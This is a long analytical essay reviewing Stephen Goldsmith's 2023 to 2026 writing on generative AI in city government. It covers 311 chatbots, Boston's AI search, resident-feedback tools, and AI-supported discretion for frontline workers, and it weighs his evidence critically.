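# Stephen Goldsmith on generative AI in local government, 2023 to 2026

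## Who Stephen Goldsmith is and what he has written on generative AI

Stephen Goldsmith is an American former prosecutor and mayor who teaches urban policy at Harvard Kennedy School and writes about how city governments use data and technology. Since 2023, much of that writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code in reply to plain-language requests. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Goldsmith wants cities to use such tools, and he argues for them largely from his experience in public office.

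Goldsmith was the elected prosecutor of Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, from 1979 to 1990, according to *Stephen Goldsmith*, his biography on the website of his Harvard program, Data-Smart City Solutions. He then served two terms as mayor of Indianapolis and became known for privatization and for making public agencies compete with private firms. He was George W. Bush's chief domestic policy adviser in the 2000 campaign, chaired the federal agency that runs AmeriCorps, and later became deputy mayor for operations in New York under Michael Bloomberg. In 2012 he founded Data-Smart City Solutions with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies. The program publishes articles, papers and a podcast that he hosts.

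Goldsmith returns to two projects from those years when he talks about AI. On the Data-Smart City Pod's *Rethinking Government in 2026* (2025), he recalled putting city transactions online in Indianapolis, which he thinks no US city had done before, and trying to set up a cross-agency data analytics center in New York. Staff resisted both. He now thinks the Indianapolis project was partly a mistake in design, because "e-government" developed alongside the ordinary system and left the old procedures unchanged. He fears that generative AI will also be added alongside existing procedures without changing them.

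He also has clients and funders in the field. Harvard Kennedy School lists his outside activities as including consulting for Esri, which makes mapping software, and for the waste-technology company Rubicon. In January 2026 the Knight Foundation, which paid for his 2022 paper on responsive cities, announced a grant of more than $3 million. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Open Data* describes the grant as helping ten communities use generative AI. Because he often recommends digital maps and cameras mounted on garbage trucks, these ties are a reason to look for evidence from outside his own program, though they don't show that money shaped a particular article.

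### The Responsive City Cycle

The framework behind his AI writing is slightly older than ChatGPT. *The Responsive City Cycle* (Goldsmith and Gardner, 2022) starts from the weaknesses in how cities usually hear from residents. (Betsy Gardner edits Data-Smart City Solutions and produces its podcast.) One channel is 311, the phone number, app or website that residents of many US cities use to report non-emergency problems and ask about services. Amen Ra Mashariki, once New York's chief data officer, told Goldsmith and Gardner that he had looked up 311 reports of rodents and found none from the housing where he grew up. When he visited, the maintenance manager said the rats were still there and people had stopped reporting them because nothing happened. Public meetings miss people too. Goldsmith held six neighborhood meetings a week as deputy mayor and still thought he was hearing from too few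 residents, and in a national study the two cite, only nine percent of respondents had attended a public meeting in the previous two years.

Their remedy is a loop that begins with a city gathering two kinds of information. Residents provide active input when they come to a meeting, answer a survey or file a 311 report. Passive input requires no effort from them and comes from sources such as air-quality or vibration sensors, or sentiment analysis, which is software that sorts posts or comments by the attitude they express. Officials combine the two, often on a map, then change a policy or repair something and tell residents what they did. Residents who see a result trust the city a little more and are more willing to take part next time, which starts the loop again. Goldsmith and Gardner warn that a city will lose trust if it collects opinions and doesn't act on them.

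Oakland is their fullest example. For a $100 million paving plan in 2019, the city's transportation department mapped race, income and school locations against street conditions. It then divided the money for local streets by a formula that counted underserved residents and miles of bad road. Some people in wealthier, whiter neighborhoods booed the official who explained it. Goldsmith and Gardner report that relations with the neglected neighborhoods improved once the paving was done, but they give no measure of trust before and after. Their other evidence is a correlation between residents interacting more with their city's social media accounts and less negative feeling about COVID-19 vaccines in that city. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who already trust city hall are more likely to follow it online. It is plausible that action builds trust, but the paper doesn't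 establish it.

Goldsmith and Gardner published on 26 October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. Goldsmith returned to the subject in *Next Level Responsiveness* (2026), written with Christopher Swope, a writer on city government. *Next Level Responsiveness* kept the loop and restated it in four steps: understand what residents want, make sense of it, act, and so increase trust. In their account, AI had strengthened nearly every step. Cameras on city buses could spot a pothole before anyone called 311, and a resident could report one by texting a photo. Software could also read meeting transcripts, emails and video, and employees with no training in data analysis could ask it questions in ordinary English. A traffic engineer might ask how many drivers ran the red light at a certain corner and adjust the signal that day, instead of waiting for a monthly or quarterly report.

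### Starting from the problem

Goldsmith pairs his enthusiasm with a rule for deciding what to adopt. He and Gardner set it out in *Disruptive Public Technology and the Need to Embrace It*, a column for Governing magazine. The column seems to date from 2023, since it lists "the much-discussed ChatGPT" among the past year's developments. They tell officials to start with the present service, rather than a product, and ask whether its quality and fairness are good enough. If they aren't, officials can ask whether a new tool would meet residents' needs, make employees "smarter in their work", and help with equity, sustainability and resilience.

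After residents complained at community meetings about access to benefits, Layan Ammouri, a policy director for a county commissioner in Multnomah County, Oregon, tried the application websites herself. She had trouble finding the right pages, and each program had a separate application. She looked for software only after this, and chose a product that reduced the repeated questions and simplified processing for county staff.

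Goldsmith has since applied the rule to training. In the 2025 podcast he said that as mayor he would pick a problem and the employee who has it, make the relevant data usable, and then teach that employee to use generative AI, rather than run general courses on it. His example was a transportation official who wants to know why most of the potholes turn up in the same places every year.

Another reason he gives for measuring the old service first is that the new one will make mistakes. On the Data-Smart City Pod's *The 100th Episode Mailbag!*, recorded in 2026, he described New York's effort to reduce ambulance calls so that crews could reach the most urgent patients sooner. Such a change helps many people but will eventually hurt someone. When that happens, a city that has published its earlier results can do more than apologize, because it can show that the change saved lives overall.

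This is sound but incomplete, because average response times may fall across a city while one neighborhood waits longer. The Governing column includes questions about equity as well as quality, so the benchmark should break results down by place and group. For a tool that answers questions, it should also include the current staff's error rate. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong is more or less accurate than the staff.

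### The phone line in Marion County

Goldsmith's favorite illustration comes from his time as prosecutor in Indiana, where the prosecutor's office collects child support. Many of the parents his office collected for, nearly all of them mothers, were receiving public assistance. Collections rose from $900,000 to $38 million a year. In the Governing column, he and Gardner attribute the rise to data matches and better online searches. An earlier version, in Data-Smart City Solutions' *7 Likely Technology Breakthroughs in 2017*, gives more of the credit to a few capable employees he put in a room with access to state and local data.

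The phone line was a response to that success. With more money moving, more parents called, and the office had hired nobody to answer them. They waited in long queues to ask when their court date was or when a check would arrive. Someone offered the office a machine that could answer such calls. Critics inside the bureaucracy objected that the technology was too new and that poor clients wouldn't know how to use it. Goldsmith thought the second objection patronizing and went ahead. Callers keyed in a case number or other identifying number, and the system answered their routine questions. It handled some 6,000 calls on its first day. In the 2026 podcast he dated this to "1978 or something", which can't be quite right, since he took office in 1979.

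The story answers the critics who had predicted that poor parents would not use a machine, since a great many calls went through it right away. It is also good evidence that the office had been failing to meet a large demand for simple facts. But the number is Goldsmith's own recollection, and it is a count of calls, not people helped. Some callers may have rung several times, or hung up and waited for a person, and a first day after months of long queues was probably not typical. He and Gardner also write that the machine freed employees for harder cases, but they don't say how much time it saved.

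The lesson may not carry over to generative AI. The Marion County machine read out an entry from a case file, so it could be wrong only if the file was wrong or the caller pressed the wrong keys. A generative system composes its answer and can produce a court date that exists in no file, worded as confidently as a real one. A parent who acts on that date may miss the hearing. Dan Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, told Goldsmith on the Data-Smart City Pod's *The Complicated Interplay* that a wrong or misleading answer from someone who represents the government is "almost worse" than no answer. He considered it "problematic" for a chatbot to answer the public without supervision.

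As a middle course, a city can connect the language software to the case file, so that the software works out what the caller wants and then retrieves the date. This would help people whose questions don't fit a keypad menu, and the software would be less likely to invent an answer, though it still could. The 6,000 calls provide little evidence of how often such a system would be right.

### Finding contractors behind new names

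Goldsmith made the most specific of his early proposals in *Could ChatGPT Help Cities Better Vet Potential Vendors?*, a June 2023 column in Government Technology. When he was deputy mayor of New York, the city's finance commissioner suggested refusing building permits to contractors who owed the city money. Goldsmith wanted to extend the rule to every company competing for city business. The heads of buildings and procurement liked the idea but didn't see how they could carry it out. An owner with debts or safety violations could set up a company under a new name, and their departments didn't have the staff to trace the connection through relatives, lawyers and associates. The city made some changes but left most of the problem unsolved.

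In the column, Goldsmith proposes giving generative AI access to the records of the finance, building, permitting, sanitation and transportation departments. He writes that it "can identify" owners who hide behind false names, shell companies or frequent changes of company. His evidence is a 2021 pilot at the UK National Archives, where staff could not keep up with the volume of digital government records. The archives tested five AI tools and found they could help select the records worth keeping permanently. Goldsmith takes this as a sign that similar tools could find bad actors in masses of documents.

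That is a big leap. The pilot used the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its success doesn't test generative AI. More importantly, the two jobs are different. An archivist, or a program helping one, can judge a document largely by reading it, but a new company's bid may not reveal who controls the company. The evidence lies in connections between records, such as a shared address, phone number or officer, and the decisive connection may not be in the city's files at all. Unlike archival records, contractors can also act to avoid selection, for example by renting another address when they learn that the city compares addresses.

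Mistakes also do more harm. If a tool misjudges a file, the archive keeps some clutter or loses something of value, but if it wrongly links two companies, an honest builder may lose public work. For illustration, if 100 of 10,000 bidders were hiding something, and a tool caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 585 companies, 495 of them innocent. A city could use such a list to decide which companies to investigate, but not which to bar.

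Goldsmith also writes in the column that OpenAI's method of training on unlabeled text reduces the need for manual labeling and human oversight. The method does reduce manual labeling in training, but it doesn't follow that people can check the results less.

The proposal is half complete by Goldsmith's own rule. He starts from a real problem that he met in office, but he gives no benchmark, such as the number of these contractors or the share that existing checks catch. A city could get one fairly cheaply by testing a tool on a mix of unrelated companies and old cases in which investigators had proved a hidden connection, then counting the connections it missed and the false ones it reported.

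### From single uses to agents

The vendor column is typical of his first pieces on generative AI, each of which covers a single task. He showed an interest in frontline workers, who deal directly with residents or sites, almost as early. In the Huttenlocher interview, which the Data-Smart City Pod released on 26 July 2023, he asked how a city could give these workers more discretion in individual cases, within the rules, and still hold them accountable. He remembered stacks of files on supervisors' desks in New York's child welfare department, more than anyone could read, and wondered whether ChatGPT could go through them.

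He took this up again that autumn with Santiago Garces, Boston's chief information officer, in *Boston experimented with using generative AI for governing. It went surprisingly well*. They describe giving 311 data to OpenAI's software and asking it for interesting analyses. It suggested looking at case times over a period and comparing neighborhoods. They concluded that employees without technical backgrounds could do such work with a little training, and would need more authority to act on what they found. The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, reposted the article on 20 November 2023. Goldsmith and Juncheng Yang later developed the idea in the journal *Urban Governance*, calling it "accountable discretion".

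By the end of 2024 he was also writing about how cities buy AI. In *Innovation Leadership Is Not Easy, but Tools, Help Are There* (Government Technology, 2024), he reported from a meeting of the GovAI Coalition, which San Jose had started a year before. The coalition by then included 550 public agencies, and its members share policy templates and information about vendors.

Goldsmith's StatGPT proposal, dated 23 July 2025, would add generative AI to Stat programs, the regular meetings in which senior officials question managers about performance data, so that ordinary employees could analyze the data themselves. In 2026 he and Oliver Wise proposed the "Agentic City", which relies on AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. In May 2026 he also published another article on discretion, one of his earlier themes.

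Shared information matters more in this latest work, because an agent can do little with one department's files. Goldsmith and Swope hope the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to databases, will let an agent search several departments' records at once. To explain rat complaints on a street, it could compare records of restaurant inspections, trash collection and street lighting. The agent would still need a complaint to start from, and the tenants in Mashariki's old building had stopped complaining.

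## Answering and hearing residents with AI

Goldsmith recommended chatbots for 311 almost six years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Help Create a More Responsive Government* (2017), a column for Government Technology, he complained that call-takers worked as "switchboard operators", searching scripts and binders for trash days and pool hours. North Carolina was then trying a bot on its internal IT help desk, where 80 to 90 percent of calls were about changing a password. He wanted cities to use similar software for 311, so that it would answer routine questions from official documents, in several languages, and employees would handle the difficult complaints.

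He was still making this argument in 2026, when he recalled on the Data-Smart City Pod that New York received 20 to 25 million calls a year while he was deputy mayor, and that 60 percent were requests for information, such as whether a driver had to move the car that day. (He called it the 911 center, though such questions go to 311.) Automating the answers would save less than 60 percent of staff time, because a parking question takes less time than a complaint about a landlord.

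Generative AI makes the old plan easier to carry out because residents can ask in their own words. Government Technology reported that Denver's 311 chatbot, Sunny, answers in 72 languages on the web and by text message. According to Goldsmith and Swope, when a resident texts a photo, the software identifies the problem and its location and opens a service request, which replaces a five-minute call.

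### Boston's website search

The best numbers on whether residents like such tools come from Boston. The new search on boston.gov compares meanings instead of looking for the literal word a visitor typed, so "cat" can lead to pages about pets and "hair salon" to pages about small businesses. It ranks the relevant pages and writes a short summary of them.

Goldsmith and his colleagues have described the result in several ways. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Stat, Meet AI*, he and Boston's Santi Garces write that satisfaction "quadrupled" with a prototype, but they give no numbers. On the podcast *StatGPT*, in August 2025, Garces said people were 30 percent happier and called the result preliminary. The City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gives figures up to December 2025, with 34.3 percent of feedback on the AI search positive, against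 10.9 percent for the traditional search, a ratio of 3.1. On a 2026 podcast, *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, Garces rounded the two figures to 34 and 10 percent and got a ratio of 3.4.

Rounding explains the difference between 3.1 and 3.4. The quadrupling came from the prototype, whose figures Boston doesn't seem to have published. The two early claims would agree if positive feedback on the prototype rose from about 10 to about 40 percent, which is both a quadrupling and a gain of 30 percentage points, but those figures are a guess.

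Garces said the city had collected tens of thousands of pieces of feedback, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures cover only visitors who chose to use the feedback buttons, and the city doesn't report assigning people to the two searches at random. The AI version ran on the 60 most visited pages, where the questions may have been easier. Visitors can also be pleased with a wrong answer. About two-thirds of the feedback on the new search wasn't positive, which Garces called "still not great".

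Boston tried the tool on one page, then on about fifty, and then replaced the old search, since the two cost about the same. City employees soon complained that the search terms they relied on no longer worked. The old search had served people who already knew the city's vocabulary, and Garces is considering a separate search for staff.

### One front door for permits

Permits are a harder case because residents often don't know what to ask for. In *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, a May 2026 article for Vital City, Goldsmith imagines a family opening a restaurant in the Bronx. They would give their information once, in any language, at a "single AI-powered front door" that sends it to every office concerned, instead of applying to a dozen agencies separately. He has also said that a permit to remodel a kitchen should take two hours instead of two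 months.

Boston has a beta search tool for construction permits that starts from the project, such as redoing a bathroom, and finds the permits that fit, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *AI Beta Looks To Simplify Boston Permitting Process*. Garces has also described a plan to run language models over the comments in 20 years of permit records to learn what applicants were trying to do when they chose a particular form.

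All this shortens the time a family spends finding and filling in forms, but it does less to shorten the time an application waits for review. If most of the two months is waiting, easier filing could make the queue longer. Software that catches a missing plan before the applicant submits would help, and Goldsmith says San Antonio and Dallas were customizing such a product. Getting from two months to two hours would still require the agencies to change how they review a kitchen.

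### From answering to acting

Goldsmith and Oliver Wise go further in *Local governments could deploy AI for good. Here's how* (Fast Company, 2026), the article that introduced the Agentic City. They imagine a mother who photographs a broken sidewalk near her child's school and sends the picture to the city. A chatbot could tell her how to report it, but an AI agent would classify the problem, send it to the right crew, follow the work across agencies and keep her informed until the repair is done. It would also warn others of similar hazards nearby.

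To do this, the software needs permission to create work orders as well as read web pages, and current information from each department involved. Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Agentic City* fairly calls the model "a vision". Even Garces, one of the most active experimenters in the field, said in the 2026 podcast that he was "not yet quite at the point" of having an agent that fully does something for him.

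Residents of Atlanta have already tried the first steps with older software. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the 311 chatbot that the city introduced in 2023. They analyzed 144 comments from a post-chat survey. They also interviewed eleven residents, four community leaders and a city official, and watched them look up information, open a case and check on one.

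The chatbot matched keywords, so people had to guess which words it recognized. One user had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem to open a case. "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" another wrote. Many people answered the question "In which city?" wrongly, typing "Atlanta" when they meant the metropolitan area, which has 140 municipalities. A person who wanted the new procedure for a business license got a link to general information and phoned 311 instead.

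Generative AI should reduce several of these failures, and one participant asked for a chatbot that would open a case from a photo, much as Goldsmith does. But some of the problems came from the city's systems behind the chatbot. The chatbot showed only whether a case was open or closed, and the official told Zhou and colleagues that the case system closed chatbot reports at a deadline even if nobody had dealt with them. An agent reading that system would tell the mother that the sidewalk was fixed while it was still broken. Repairs also depend on funding. When someone reported a damaged sidewalk at a community meeting, the council member agreed that it was a priority and promised to repair it once there was money.

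People also tended to report shared problems, such as a leaking hydrant, but the chatbot didn't show them whether anyone else had reported the same one. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing the number of neighbors with the same complaint, which might prompt people to press the city together. Their sample can't show how common these problems with the chatbot were, because nearly all the interviewees took an interest in civic affairs and the chatbot handled only 2.58 percent of the city's 311 requests in 2024.

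### Asking less of residents

Even a working 311 line gives a city information only about the problems people report. Soon after Goldsmith became mayor of Indianapolis, he opened a park that his predecessor had begun, and older neighbors complained that the designers had put the basketball courts, which were noisy at night, on their side of the park. He tells the story in Bloomberg Cities' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*, where he argues that AI can help officials and residents see a place in the same way.

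Goldsmith and Swope sort resident feedback by the effort it requires. "High-burden" feedback means going to a meeting or focus group, writing a letter or making a phone call. "Low-burden" feedback takes a minute or two, like answering a poll or texting a photo. "No-burden" feedback, which the 2022 paper called passive input, includes sensor readings and online posts. In Los Angeles, software from the company Zencity captures about 10 million posts, comments and other interactions related to city operations each month.

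Several European cities use an AI tool called dembrane at meetings. It records small-group discussions and summarizes where people agree and disagree. It also sends vague comments back to the speakers so they can clarify them.

The no-burden methods appeal to Goldsmith partly because they might reach residents kept from calling 311 by language, unfamiliarity with the system or fear of city hall. Some of these residents post about their neighborhoods, but the rest look the same in social media data as people with nothing to complain about. Collecting the posts also raises privacy questions that a voluntary survey avoids.

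Few city halls have the staff to read thousands of public comments. Goldsmith wants AI to group the comments, name the themes, summarize recurring points and pick out unusual comments. Software can group "Main Street is too dark" with "fix the lights on Main" even though they share only one important word. It should also link each theme to the original comments, because a summary can mislead. A theme called "downtown parking" might combine comments asking for more parking with comments asking for less, and an official who opens the originals will see the difference. Goldsmith also wants cities to show residents which comments led to a particular decision.

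### Eight thousand people in Bowling Green

Goldsmith's biggest example is Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. They could post ideas on a website and vote on other people's, as Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains. The voting ran on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. A tool from Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, then grouped the ideas by theme and measured agreement on each. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. The roughly 4,000 different ideas fell into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026).

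Goldsmith and Swope's statement that 8,000 of the city's 75,000 residents answered an open-ended question isn't quite right. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported that the site was open to adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the wider region, and that they took part anonymously. Some participants probably lived outside the city, so 75,000 is the wrong base. Many may also have voted without writing anything.

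A more serious problem is that the participants chose themselves. In *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, said he was pleased that redeveloping the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback". That figure covers only the people who voted on the idea, who may differ from other residents.

Suppose that 30,000 of 75,000 people want a project and 45,000 oppose it. If 16 percent of the supporters and only 7 percent of the opponents go to the website, it will record 4,800 people in favor and 3,150 against. About 60 percent of the nearly 8,000 participants would then support the project, even though 60 percent of the population opposes it. Doubling the turnout on both sides would not reduce the error. A random sample of about 540 people would usually come within four or five percentage points of the true level of support.

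A website that stays open for a month is still a good way to collect ideas from more people. Traditional hearings in the county had drawn "the same small, predictable group" and left out shift workers and young adults, according to the National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* (2026). An idea can be useful even if the person who suggests it isn't representative, but the county would need a proper survey to learn how many residents share it. Cities have the same problem with 311 complaints. On the podcast *Redefining City Governance with Generative AI*, Garces called them "a biased dataset" because they come only from people with the time and confidence to complain, and said that cities such as Kansas City and South Bend use surveys to compensate.

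### Weighting the panel in Oshkosh

Oshkosh, Wisconsin, tries to correct for who takes part in its surveys. About 10 percent of its 60,000 residents belong to a standing survey panel on a platform from the company Polco. The city surveys residents every year about its services and runs smaller polls on topics like overnight parking and all-terrain vehicles. Goldsmith and Swope acknowledge that the panel doesn't mirror the city, but point out weighting can bring the results closer to the city's population by age, gender, race, neighborhood and other attributes.

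If people over 65 make up 30 percent of the replies and 15 percent of the city, for example, each of their answers counts half, and younger people's answers count for more. This weighting corrects for characteristics that the city knows about and includes in the calculation, but not for willingness to join a panel. A 25-year-old who volunteers to answer questions about parking rules may think about city government differently from one who doesn't, and weighting makes the volunteer's opinion count more. Even so, the panel is likely to represent residents better than a weeknight town hall, which Goldsmith and Swope say attracts advocacy groups, people with particular grievances, and older and richer residents.

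### Vans in Sugar Land

Goldsmith and Swope connect listening with spending most directly in their account of Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000. The city's surveys found high satisfaction with every service except public transportation. The city hired a company to run subsidized vans that residents could book on demand, and later surveys showed "a 50% increase" in satisfaction with transit. When new council members questioned the $10 million investment, the city manager produced an analysis of survey comments and social media posts that showed continued support.

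Goldsmith and Swope don't give the starting level, and without it the 50 percent means very little. Satisfaction could have risen from 10 to 15 percent or from 40 to 60 percent, or they may mean a rise of 50 percentage points. The number of respondents also matters. The city's 2023 survey had 544, according to Community Impact's *Sugar Land survey shows 97% of residents rate the city as a good place to live* (2024). With two random samples of that size, a rise from 10 to 15 percent would barely exceed the usual margin of error.

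It isn't clear which surveys the "before" and "after" figures come from. Sugar Land surveyed residents every two or three years between 2015 and 2023, and now runs a quarterly *Sugar Land Community Survey* (2026) on Zencity's platform. If the figures come from different surveys, a change in the questions or in how the city found respondents could account for part of the rise.

The cost is uncertain too. In October 2024 the City of Sugar Land (2024) announced $1.5 million in bond money for the van pilot, which it shared with Fort Bend County. The $10 million may include later years, other contributors or other transportation projects. Goldsmith and Swope call the comparison of satisfaction with dollars "a powerful new tool" and leave local leaders to decide whether the result was worth the money, but the figures they have published so far are not enough to calculate satisfaction per dollar.

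Ridership makes the satisfaction figure harder to interpret. The service began in March 2025 and averaged 267 trips a week by the end of May, according to Community Impact's *Sugar Land* (2025). That is about one weekly trip for every 450 residents. These were early months, and the city had just enlarged the service area. But if use stayed near that level, most of the people who said they were more satisfied can't have been regular riders. They may have been glad to have the vans available for themselves later on or for a parent who no longer drives, which is a real benefit but a different one from getting people to work.

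Zencity has an interest in how Sugar Land's results are seen. It supplied the city's platform, including the software that analyzed the comments, and Goldsmith and Swope quote its chief executive on the promise of the method. Goldsmith said in the August 2025 podcast that a Harvard workshop for 14 cities on his ideas about AI and city performance had "some support from Zencity and NTT". The figures may still be right, and Sugar Land could settle most of the questions about them by publishing the survey tables.

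### Modest tools and large promises

D. Dowd Muska, who writes about public policy from a limited-government perspective, thinks cities should set more modest goals for AI. In *City HAL 9000* (Pacific Research Institute, 2024), he recalls that enthusiasts around the turn of the century expected the internet to reinvent government. He sees no sign that it let governments serve taxpayers with fewer employees, and he says it brought new problems, including ransomware attacks. He prefers tools like Archie, a chat and text service in Bakersfield, California, which he found useful for questions about animal control and business licenses.

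Goldsmith shares some of this disappointment because he thinks his own e-government project left the old procedures alone, but he draws the opposite lesson. In the 2026 podcast with Garces, he called changing how everyone gets permits "the truly disruptive opportunity", in contrast to a bot that answers one question more efficiently. He and Swope end their paper by agreeing that what matters is whether technology improves residents' lives in "tangible ways that they can feel", not the technology itself. They want cities to track satisfaction with the roads instead of the number of potholes filled.

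The results for services so far are closer to Muska's view. Boston's gain came from a better search box, and none of Goldsmith's examples yet covers a repair from the photo to the finished sidewalk. But Muska was writing before cities had tried agents, and a disappointing experience with websites is weak evidence about software that can open and track a work order. Satisfaction is also an incomplete test of such software, because residents may like a service that few of them use, or thank the city for a repair that a computer has only marked as closed. For the broken sidewalk, the city could send the mother a photo of the finished work and ask whether the problem is gone.

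## Giving frontline workers better tools and more discretion

Employees still have to make many decisions, such as whether a family qualifies for help or a kitchen is clean enough. Goldsmith thinks frontline workers spend too much of the day on the tasks around those decisions. He wants AI to find the records, summarize the documents, draft the report and fill in the forms so that, as he writes in his Vital City article, the worker "spends less time typing and more time judging". In The Agentic City, public employees also keep working alongside the AI agents.

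For this to succeed, the software has to save time even after counting the time spent checking its output, and employees need the authority to act on their judgment. Goldsmith has some evidence that AI can find useful information, but very little yet about what workers do with the time it frees.

### Casework in New Jersey and Memphis

A family in trouble may need help with food, health care and rent from separate offices that each keep their own records. New Jersey uses AI to link records from SNAP (food aid), Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other systems into a fuller picture of each household. In his Bloomberg Cities article, Goldsmith cites Dave Cole, the state's chief innovation officer, who says this has helped identify about 100,000 families a year who were eligible for benefits but would otherwise have gone without them.

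This is the largest result Goldsmith gives for AI in casework, but it is an official's count of the families the state found, and he doesn't say how many went on to receive benefits. Some might have applied later on their own. Linking records also doesn't require generative AI, since Goldsmith's prosecutor's office matched data to collect child support decades ago. Finding eligible families is also different from giving caseworkers more discretion.

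Memphis comes closer to what Goldsmith has in mind. The city gives community organizations chatbots so that a case manager talking to someone about domestic violence can also answer questions about unrelated benefits. He gives no figures on how often case managers use the chatbots or how often the answers are right.

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes a similar chatbot that a nonprofit built for case managers in Los Angeles. The handbook for one county relief program runs to 417 pages. The chatbot answers from rules that case managers and designers have approved, and links to the original text. The links are important because, according to a Stanford evaluation that Shorey cites, even legal AI tools built on vetted sources regularly produced inaccurate summaries or cited sources that didn't exist. A case manager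 who knows about domestic violence but not food benefits, the kind of worker the Memphis chatbots are meant to help, may not notice a wrong answer.

Goldsmith also writes that AI is "starting to give caseworkers more time and space" to help a struggling family, but he doesn't say how much time. Other evidence is mixed. In a Pennsylvania pilot, employees of 14 state agencies saved an average of more than 90 minutes a day by using tools like ChatGPT to draft emails and summarize reports, according to a guest post on Technical.ly. But in a 2024 study listed by The Jeff-alytics Podcast, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI didn't help police officers write reports faster. The time saved probably depends on how much of the job is typing rather than getting the facts right.

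Boston has run a better test, a randomized trial with Harvard researchers of a tool called Bidbot. Bidbot answers employees' questions about how to buy something and helps them draft the paperwork, using about 60 documents of state rules, city policies and templates. The city doesn't let it grade bids. Santi Garces said on Data-Smart City Solutions' podcast in August 2025 that the trial had produced "some really great results", but Boston had not yet published them.

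He also described using AI to write 20-word summaries of 19 years of city council votes, for about $4. The first attempts, with older models, were worse, which is a reason to discount one of Shorey's examples, a test for the Australian government in which people summarized regulatory documents better than AI on every measure. With current models, writing a summary costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is the employee's time spent checking it.

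### Why rules replaced judgment

Faster paperwork doesn't help workers whose rules leave them nothing to decide. Goldsmith proposes accountable discretion, which gives frontline workers more room for judgment while using technology to keep their decisions traceable and reviewable. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) trace the idea to a 2014 book by Goldsmith and Susan Crawford.

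In the Vital City article, Goldsmith blames much of the rigidity on reformers who responded to the corruption of Tammany Hall, New York's old political machine, by adding rules and oversight. Unions later won work rules that protected their members from abusive supervisors but also limited what managers could change. Goldsmith dealt with the results as deputy mayor. Residents asked for a longer walk signal so that older people could cross a wide street, but the traffic engineering manual did not allow it. Procurement rules required the city to choose the lowest bidder for a park, even if another company would do better work.

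Goldsmith and Yang explain why such rules persist. A supervisor or auditor can easily check whether an inspector fined everyone who broke a rule. If the inspector may make exceptions, the supervisor has to find out whether each one was sensible or a favor to a friend. Nobody has time to read that many files, so governments restrict exceptions. Goldsmith acknowledged on the Data-Smart City Pod that bureaucratic routines keep people from abusing their discretion, even though they infuriate the public.

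AI could make workers' decisions easier to check. The software gives the worker the relevant facts when she has to decide. The traffic engineer, for example, could see pedestrian counts, crash data and the ages of nearby residents in seconds, and adjust the signal without waiting six months for someone to revise the manual. The software records who made the decision and why. Later it searches thousands of those records for unusual patterns and picks out a few cases for a supervisor to read. Goldsmith and Yang illustrate their argument with a curve, not based on data, on which more discretion means less accountability. They argue that AI can move the whole curve outward so that a city gets more of both.

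### The pizzeria in Queens

Goldsmith's favorite example is a restaurant owner in Queens who complained that health inspectors had fined him for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he was making pizzas. Goldsmith writes that with AI, the inspector would see that this was the first such problem in an otherwise clean kitchen, give a warning instead of a fine, and explain how to meet the purpose of the rule.

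The example compares a remembered fine with a predicted better inspection. Most of the improvement would come from allowing the inspector to give a warning. An ordinary database could show her the restaurant's past violations, but no database could show her how long the cheese had been out. AI might help more after the decision, when she has to write down her reasons. If she can dictate them in a minute, she is more likely to record the warning properly. The next inspector needs that record, because without it the restaurant could get a warning every year as if it had never had one before.

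Goldsmith then turns to her supervisor. If one inspector gives warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods, he writes, "that is a coaching conversation". If fines in a borough follow the owner's race more closely than the severity of the violation, the city has found a problem that the old system would have hidden.

In an invented example of what a supervisor could learn from the first of these patterns, each inspector handles 100 violations. The typical inspector gives 20 warnings, but two give 40.

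| Inspector | First-time minor violations | Other violations | Warnings | Share of first-time minor violations that got a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical peer | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Inspector A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Inspector B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 100% |

All three fine every restaurant for the other violations. Inspector A treats cases as her peers do but happens to visit many new restaurants that are making their first small mistakes. Inspector B sees the usual mix and is twice as lenient. Both would appear on the supervisor's list with the same warning rate, and the supervisor could tell them apart only by breaking that rate down by type of violation.

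Even the breakdown can mislead, because the inspectors record which violations are minor. A supervisor who suspected Inspector B of going easy on a friend could send someone else to inspect a few of the same kitchens. The supervisor should also check whether the restaurants that received warnings fixed the problem. If they fixed it as often as the restaurants that paid fines, Inspector B may be using her discretion as Goldsmith hopes, and her peers may be too strict.

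Small numbers cause false alarms as well. Suppose each inspector has handled only ten violations and has a 20 percent chance of giving a warning each time. An inspector would give two warnings on average, but would have about a 12 percent chance of giving four or more. In a department with 40 such inspectors, about five would have at least double the normal rate by chance.

### Three European cases

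Goldsmith and Yang call their paper conceptual and illustrate it with cases from other researchers. The three main cases involve warning, prediction and rule-based systems, not generative AI. Goldsmith and Yang include them because governments often combine such tools with newer AI.

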